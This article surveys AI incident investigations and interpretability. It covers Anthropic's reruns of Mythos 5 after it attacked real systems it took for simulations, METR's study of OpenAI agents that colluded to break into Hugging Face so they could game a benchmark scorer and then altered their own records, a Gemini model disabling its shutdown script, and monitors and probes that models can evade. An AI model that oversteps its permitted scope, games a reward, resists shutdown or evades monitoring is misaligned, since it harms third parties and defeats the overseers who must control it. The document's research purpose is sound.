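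The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent. The copies were answering a direct question, while the agent was only thinking aloud. They also hadn't seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access, and the agent had some reason to trust it. But the agent never systematically tested its surroundings, and it tended to take realistic details as signs of an especially elaborate simulation. The internal research model, in another of the incidents, did spend a long time testing whether its environment was real. It judged 31% of the evidence from that period to be real, while copies that saw each piece alone judged 66% to be real.

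Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions changed over the course of the run. Around action 70, shortly after it settled on its harmful plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that it might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250. After the first compaction, around action 870, it dropped almost to zero and stayed there while the agent carried out the plan. It jumped to about 40% after the second compaction, around action 1,690.

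Compaction doesn't alter the model's weights or the outside world, so the jumps presumably came from the text the model was working from. Perhaps the first summary kept the conclusion that everything was simulated but dropped the doubts, as the airline agent's summary dropped the exception for vouchers. Anthropic notes the jumps but doesn't test an explanation.

The answers also varied with the audience. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked in the ordinary way and 27% when told that its answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead.

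Anthropic points out that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. The model may also have had no settled belief and produced a new estimate to fit each question. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### What would have stopped it

Resampling avoids much of this difficulty because it tests what changes the model's actions, without relying on what the model says about itself. Anthropic repeatedly reran Mythos 5 from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. Adding evidence that the systems were real raised the share of reruns in which the model noted that they might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took the harmful step in about 45% of reruns whether the researchers added that evidence, evidence that the systems were fake, or nothing.

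This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, weakening the belief should have made the behaviour less common. Only an unambiguous message that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from taking that route. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, a limit the original prompt had not set. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The reminder was still in the model's context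 after those turns, so a list of the instructions an agent has received may be a poor guide to which ones still affect it.

Claude Opus 4.7 had done something similar in a separate incident, attacking a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, but its reasons seem to have been different. In answer to follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the company's systems. Resampling supported this account.

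| What the researchers added | How often Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only to read data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

A developer who looked only at the models' actions might have given both the same extra training, such as practice in recognising real systems. The reruns suggest such training would not have helped Opus 4.7, which had already identified the company as real.

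The experiments also weakened Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond better. Anthropic had based this on the internal research model, which stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When the researchers restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original run was clearly lucky. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions for an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

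These percentages come from AI graders, and Anthropic's staff could check only some of their judgements. The company has more confidence in differences between conditions, such as that between 90% and 40%, than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both.

### Weak signals from inside the model

Both internal tools gave some evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Neither "probably" nor "perhaps" appeared in the text, but the template lens found raised scores for such words at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

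The NLA results are more striking, but harder to interpret. In 234 actions, the agent's reasoning explicitly described something as simulated. For 44 of these, or 19%, the NLA's description indicated that it was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. In one case, the reasoning referred to a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real one. But NLAs often get details wrong, as the tests on Opus 4.6 showed. The page was also real, so the NLA might have been describing what the page looked like rather than what the model had concluded about it. It would help to know how often NLAs describe something as real when the model is looking at a convincing fake.

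The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions. They ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted the answer only if at least three runs mentioned rationalisation at ten or more tokens. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless, 103, or 4%, met this standard. In one run, the NLA described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument that it could continue, so the NLA may only have been describing the text.

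For the research model, the same test found rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers (about 5%) in which it said it wouldn't act against real targets and then carried on. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison is a useful control if there were enough such answers. With only about 15, the same 5% rate would produce no hits roughly half the time.

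Anthropic calls the interpretability results inconclusive on their own, which seems right. They agree with the follow-up answers and the resampling, but alone they would hardly have justified withdrawing the July claim. No one steered the model's activations to test whether the apparent doubt affected its actions, although researchers had done this for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6.

### No single cause

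Anthropic searched the training data for what led Mythos 5 to reason this way and found no single root cause. It did find milder examples of the same reasoning during training. Some tasks on mock websites had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that has spent most of its training in simulations may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

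But this reasoning became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. A better-supported partial cause is that Anthropic released a version of the model trained without exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The company had also trained a version with those exercises, but staff found the one without them more usable. Anthropic now considers releasing that version a mistake.

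To test this, the researchers went back to a point midway through training and continued with a wider range of such exercises. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. This is an intervention on training, much as resampling is an intervention on a transcript. It suggests a way for developers to reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't explain what changed inside the model.

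It is harder to tell how much newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. On real systems, they may cause harm more or less often than they did in the simulation.

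The same uncertainty arises in a separate case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, concerns tests in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report alongside Anthropic's. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test.

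AISI also ran into a problem with the evidence. The news site The Record reports that the smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning seemed at one point to refuse to continue, and produced text declining to help with harmful plans. AISI took this as evidence that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. But if the summarising model refuses, investigators who depend on its summaries could lose the reasoning they most need to see.

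### Twelve hundred agents and three investigators

The Hugging Face investigation had far more material to cover in far less time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between late July and mid-August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought.

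The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs in it can't be beaten in the intended way. According to the investigators, many agents concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. After reading a published paper about the benchmark, they believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this check worked, but OpenAI wasn't running it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers, and could have received full marks by submitting them.

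The agents' chains of thought strongly support parts of this account. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, and some expressed ethical doubts, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. Some risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

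Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so nobody could have read them all. If a typical transcript has five million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, an investigator reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read it, or about six weeks of full-time work. Reading all 1,300 would take 325,000 hours, or more than 160 working years. Much of a transcript is program output that a reader could skim, but even at ten times the speed, the work would take more than 16 working years.

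Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their limit to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each takes about 16 minutes. The team searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents.

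The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and reading them became the slow part. The investigators say they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from the searches on large joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks.

### Analysts that sympathise with their subjects

The AI analysts made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Classifications also depended on how strictly the analyst read the instructions. For one kind of behaviour, the share of agents involved was about 20% under a narrow reading and around 50% under earlier, looser ones.

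Spot checks were difficult because short passages made little sense without their context. The investigators at first thought a recurring term on the board was the name of a project phase. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

A subtler problem was that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a harmful change as a routine one, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first had overstated the problem because other agents on the board had approved the change.

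Anthropic found a similar weakness in a monitor that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The research model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which would probably have missed that incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. Investigators who use AI to read transcripts may therefore need to run each search twice, with and without the chain of thought.

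The investigation also had a conflict of interest. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model to report on the misconduct of its own copies. They saw no sign that it lied, but aren't confident that they would have noticed. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

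They checked the completeness of the data more rigorously. After the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They found the author of only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

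The company then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. The investigators traced 99 of a new sample of 100 messages to an author, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity. One miss in 100 rules out a figure below about 95%, so "well over" is slightly generous, but the test is a good one and takes little work. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had also altered the record of their own actions, though all the cases the investigators found were small experiments.

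### The terms of access

The investigators' independence had limits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which excluded later events, including the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed 30 and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. Critics can fairly say that a company under investigation shouldn't decide what the public learns.

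METR defends itself in the report. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report says so. They took no payment apart from the credits. They also point out that OpenAI asked them back twice and gave them more data each time. Without this cooperation, which they say greatly improved the report, they would have had only the 30%.

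Their reply makes it unlikely that OpenAI dictated the findings, but OpenAI may still have influenced what they emphasized. Its feedback led to changes in tone as well as corrections, and readers can't see the earlier drafts.

Similar terms have applied at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future.

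### Why one account goes deeper

The two investigations differ in depth mainly because Anthropic could run its model again. The main model in the OpenAI case was an internal research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said even its own researchers couldn't use it. So Wijk and colleagues could not ask it follow-up questions, restart it from an edited transcript or record its activations. They had only what the agents wrote and did, roughly the evidence Anthropic had in July when it reached a conclusion it later withdrew.

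The central part of the explanation for the OpenAI agents' behavior is that impossible tasks drove them to cheat. The agents' reasoning supports this, but nobody could test it by changing the task. Anthropic ran such a test on the research model. When the model's target became unreachable, the researchers restarted it with a new instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up within four turns every time. The same experiment on the OpenAI agents might have shown whether letting them end the task would have kept them off the message board altogether.

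Another untested explanation is that the agents joined the attack because their peers asked them to, and would have joined in something harmless just as readily. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances. If the model had been available, an investigator could have removed the peers' messages from a transcript and counted how many agents still took part.

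The other obstacle was scale. Anthropic could study one transcript closely because a single agent had caused the harm. In the OpenAI case, an agent often acted because of a message from another agent, whose reasons for sending it were in another transcript of several million tokens. Even if the model had been available, restarting one agent would have meant simulating replies from hundreds of others.

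Case reports like these can establish that something happened and that a particular change would have prevented it. They can also refute an explanation, as the reruns of Mythos 5 did. They don't reliably show how common a problem is, because investigators start with runs that went wrong. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, but the main set of transcripts covered only those that had used the message board. Without the others for comparison, Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell what distinguished an agent that looked for help from one that gave up or solved its task.

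Anthropic's evidence about causes is better, but its own staff chose the experiments, ran them and graded the results with the company's own models. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it, and has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the same incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. In July, the company said it was also discussing giving METR access to run the models. That access would let outsiders repeat the scope reminder and the other reruns.

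## What AI companies do with interpretability before and after release

Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 helped explain harm the model had already done. A company can also look inside a model before release, when it can still retrain the model or withhold it. VandeHei and Allen report that every leading AI company now has a team working out what its models are doing. The companies' public documents partly show how much weight they give these teams' findings.

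### Evidence in release decisions

Anthropic publishes many of its interpretability findings about new models in the models' system cards. These findings usually answer a question about one behaviour, such as why Opus 4.6 replied in Russian or whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

The Sonnet 4.5 finding was important but gave little reason to hold the model back. Sonnet had said it suspected a test in more than 80 of the 100 scenarios. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the misbehaviour rate of about 8% under steering was close to the worst result, since most steering settings gave between 0 and 5%. Sonnet's predecessor had a rate of about 11%, so even the worst result was no argument for keeping the older model.

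Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their instructions or values. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The evidence about the model's intentions includes an alignment audit, monitoring of its training data, trial use inside the company and experience with earlier models. In discussing the earlier models, Anthropic says it is "further reassured by the limited amount" of white-box investigation it has done. The investigation does seem limited, since the published audits explain few behaviours.

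Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its case about misalignment, none of them specifically about interpretability. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models, its attempts to deliberately produce misaligned models, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

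Anthropic thinks each of these on its own makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. If each cut the odds to a third and they were independent, all four together would cut the odds to 1/81 of their original value. If one undetected problem weakened several of them at once, they would cut the odds much less. One possible problem of this kind, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A reliable white-box check would be especially valuable here.

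In the published audits, interpretability has changed how Anthropic understands its test results and has helped it trace a fault to the training data. None of the audits records Anthropic delaying or cancelling a release because of what it found inside a model. They may understate the effect of interpretability, since a company that fixes a fault before release has little reason to announce a delay. Harmful behaviour has had a more visible effect. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the incidents of 2026.

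OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, came mostly from the model's written reasoning. The clearest evidence that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind use model internals in practice comes from monitoring.

### DeepMind turns to measurable problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two kinds of reason. Models had begun to show behaviour that researchers had previously only theorised about, such as recognising tests, so researchers now had real problems to work on. The field's useful results had also come from partial understanding, while near-complete understanding still looked far off. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Neel Nanda, said the most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

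The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a proxy task, a test on current models meant to measure progress towards that goal. For example, a team that wants to expose a scheming model might practise on auditing games, in which researchers look for an objective deliberately planted in a model. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but ideally for no more than two weeks before they try to show that their insights help with some task.

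AI companies also try simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and was told that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The researchers explained this behaviour without examining the model's activations. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

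In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws a similar lesson from Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

### Anthropic follows, for different reasons

Anthropic's team changed its focus more gradually. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had mainly wanted to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to monitor models for misalignment they don't put into words and find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

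DeepMind's team was responding partly to disappointing methods, whereas Lindsey mostly cites new demand for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so black-box monitors have less to read. Investigations of incidents also often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Anthropic increasingly has to explain such incidents to the public.

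The two teams may still disagree about how to do the research. DeepMind's researchers described Lindsey's group in 2025 as five people who would take a strange behaviour and try features, probes and steering on it until they could explain it. They found objective tasks useful as a final check but were wary of relying on them during the research. DeepMind's team thought this approach had worked unusually well, but didn't recommend it to most other researchers.

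### The case for the ambitious aim

One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that researchers can almost never say in advance how a major discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. A field that funds only work expected to be useful within ten years would probably miss discoveries like these. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

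DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team argues that researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. It also finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the pragmatic approach judges success. Looking inside a model takes more work than reading its output, so when both methods compete on the same task, the projects that survive are those that score best on the metric, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding of the model. The article also says that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the description may be invented. That is too harsh,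 since Anthropic used such descriptions to find the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies.

*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly supports the change, raises the more practical question of how researchers would notice that a proxy task no longer reflected the real goal. DeepMind's team also warns of this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that passes its benchmark by catching only open admissions such as "I should lie now". The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxies could fail, but the review objects that it doesn't say who should do this, when or how.

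The problem could even affect the Sonnet 4.5 result, which both DeepMind's team and the review treat as a success. The steering vector may have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the researchers partly caused the behaviour they thought they were uncovering. DeepMind's team doesn't believe this happened, but says it is important to check. A fuller account of the mechanism would settle the question, so some researchers have good reason to keep working towards one.

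### Monitoring a model as it runs

Probes suit live monitoring because the model has already computed the activations they read. If a layer has 5,000 activations per token, a simple probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 100 billion, or 20 million times as many. Companies can therefore run a probe on everything and use a check that needs more computation only on suspicious cases.

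DeepMind tested this arrangement in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The best probes performed about as well as classifiers that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at a fraction of the cost, and better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Language models handle unfamiliar inputs better, so the researchers combined the two. The combined system called the language model less than 10% of the time, yet it missed a smaller share of harmful cases than the language model did alone. The lower miss rate suggests that the probe correctly decided some cases that the language model would have got wrong.

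Long inputs are harder to classify with probes. A common type of probe averages its scores over the whole input, which can hide a short harmful passage. DeepMind's researchers developed MultiMax, a design that relies on the highest scores and was more accurate on long prompts. But when a probe uses maximum scores, a longer input gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million triggered an alarm, nearly 10% of harmless inputs of 100,000 tokens would trigger one.

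DeepMind used these findings in probes that now help stop people from misusing Gemini for cyberattacks. These probes look for a known kind of request, and researchers can write as many examples of it as they need. Examples of a model hiding its intentions are much harder to collect, because someone first has to establish what the model intended.

OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic in which the probes run first, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them and a further automated investigation, before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Layers like these can reduce false alarms, but they can also miss real cases. If a probe catches 90% of real cases and a reviewer confirms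 90% of those, together they catch 81%.

In July, OpenAI wasn't even monitoring the written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Henry quotes the company's estimate that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Probes might also catch the kind of cheating that led to that attack. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in a task to earn a reward, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Nobody has shown that these probes would have stopped the Hugging Face agents.

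A model can also learn to evade a probe. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although the researchers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Developers have both, so they could accidentally cause the same failure if they rewarded a model for not triggering the probe.

### Who can look inside

Neither customers nor rival developers can run probes on a closed model. After DeepMind's work on shutdown, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given the clearer instruction. DeepMind's researchers could only speculate that models trained on coding treat a shutdown script as a puzzle to solve.

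Anyone can download an open model such as Kimi K3, but most university groups don't have enough memory to load it. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

A developer that has a model's weights may still not examine its activations. Henry found that neither METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the word "activation" or "interpretability." As far as those reports show, nobody examined the main model's internals during the attack.

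Outside evaluators usually depend on what a company gives them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of its report on Opus 4.6, a draft of an internal review and answers to about two dozen questions. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about evaluation awareness, which METR thought might weaken the alignment assessment. Outsiders can make that argument from documents, but they need access to the model's activations to measure the effect by steering.

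METR had less information for its October review of the misalignment section of the August *Risk Report*, and Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight". With only Anthropic's document, they could check whether the company's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but they couldn't repeat the audits, look at activations or find out what Anthropic had left out. Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes to the review and didn't alter its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the review as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

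In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for disclosing alarming information it could have kept private, but adds the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Reviewers who have only the company's document have to make the same assumption.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

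On 5 November, METR published two reports, based on extensive access, about how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Greater access let METR check more, but readers of the report still can't check most of the key evidence.

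Access to a company's evidence doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Hubinger, who remarked that audits are getting hard, works at Anthropic, so access isn't the only difficulty. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, worries that talk of outside audits is premature. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests are also hard to interpret, because training may have taught the model only to do well on them.

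## Proposals for closing the gap, and the evidence for each

Access alone doesn't guarantee an explanation, so researchers and companies have proposed ways to explain AI more deeply, more quickly, or across whole systems. Some also propose slowing AI development until the explanations catch up.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

In automated interpretability, AI agents guess what a part of a model does and test the guess. An agent might search a database for relevant passages, form a hypothesis, train a probe to check it, and revise the hypothesis if the probe does badly. Thousands of agents can work at once, so the main benefit is speed, which addresses the gap in time. Agents might also narrow the gap in depth by working through explanations with too many parts for a person to follow, although people would then depend on the agents' summaries.

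How well agents do depends on the task. In the tests described earlier, they labelled single neurons well and found planted flaws in up to 58% of AuditBench investigations. But when they had an NLA and no training data, they succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time in discovering why a model misbehaved. Of these tasks, that one is the closest to what people want from an explanation of a deployed system.

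Agents are cheap enough to run many times. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one correct account about 80% of the time. But on average, eight or nine of the ten would be wrong, and someone would have to recognise a correct one, which is much harder with a real model than in a game with a known answer.

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts that automated interpretability will make progress that matters for safety, but only if people can verify that progress automatically. It warns that a simple version may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives.

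Agents can't yet be trusted to verify their own work. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a framework that tests whether an AI research agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. Some agents claimed to have done ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. The speaker argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is at least partly automated too, and that nobody has the tools to evaluate the agents that would do it. METR's investigators had similar trouble with AI analysts at OpenAI.

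This problem is less serious for explanations that make a testable prediction. If an agent reports that a model reaches "Austin" through "Texas", ordinary code can replace "Texas" with "California" and record the new answer. People then need to trust the test, but not the agent that suggested it. A report that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to check, because the agent may have searched badly.

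The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, proposes a different check: whether an explanation helps a model's user notice its mistakes. If a family doctor uses a model to make medical predictions, for example, an automated system should explain in medical terms which features and pathways led to a prediction, without trying to persuade the doctor that the prediction is right. Researchers could test this by giving doctors a mixture of correct and incorrect predictions and counting how many errors they catch with and without the explanations.

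Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page describes a more ambitious project to train specialised models that are superhuman at testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour. If this succeeds, people will need checks like the "California" test even more, because they won't be able to judge the specialised models' answers by reading them.

### Models designed to be readable

Researchers could instead make models easier to interpret from the start. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. In an ordinary network, a neuron might connect to 4,000 others. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, as in OpenAI's sparsest models, that neuron has about four connections, few enough for a person to trace.

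One of these models learned to close quotations in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. Early neurons detected that a quotation had begun and whether its mark was single or double. An attention component later found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text, where the model produced a matching one. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything outside this circuit, but not when they removed the circuit itself. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

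Training sparse models is the most direct attempt to close the gap in depth, and it could also narrow the gap in time by reducing the work needed after training. But OpenAI's researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a company that switched to sparse models would be roughly three to four years behind its competitors. The researchers also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

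Readable models may not always have such large drawbacks. Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1 became easier to interpret without growing larger, though it only recognises images. OpenAI's researchers also had some early success linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the sparse model had a predictable effect on the ordinary one. A developer could then keep the capable model and use the sparse one to study particular behaviours. That would require far fewer resources, but the link would have to hold for the behaviours that matter.

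Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes to control what a model learns. Suppose a developer trains a model on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. For each token, training computes a gradient *g*, which shows how the activations would have to change for the model to fit the text better. Goodfire breaks this down with a sparse autoencoder, scoring each feature by

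*s* = average over tokens of *f* × (*d* · *g*)

where *f* is how active the feature is and *d* is its direction. The scores suggest what the model is about to learn from the text. In Goodfire's example, it would learn the maths and the pirate talk, and also a habit of starting sentences with "So". The developer could then keep the maths and reject the rest.

Goodfire found that removing the direction for pirate talk from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent it. It says that other algorithms do work, at least for fairly simple behaviours. In its main example, a probe that detects made-up facts supplied the reward during reinforcement learning. To keep the model from learning to fool the probe, Goodfire ran the probe on a copy of the model whose weights stayed fixed. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still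 detect made-up facts in the trained model. This evidence comes from a company that sells the approach, but it counters the common claim that training against a probe always ruins the probe.

A harder objection is that developers who train a model with interpretability tools can no longer use those tools as an independent test of it. Amodei's 2025 essay proposed using the tools as a final check on a finished model. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. That should help if the two sets miss different things, but probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on directions in the same activations, so they may miss the same things.

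How interpretable a model is also depends on who is interpreting it. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues) uses an automated research loop to create statistical models that AI agents can interpret easily. These models are for tabular data and are much simpler than language models, but applying the same idea to language models could make them easier for AI investigators to interpret without making them easier for people.

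### Models that teach people about themselves

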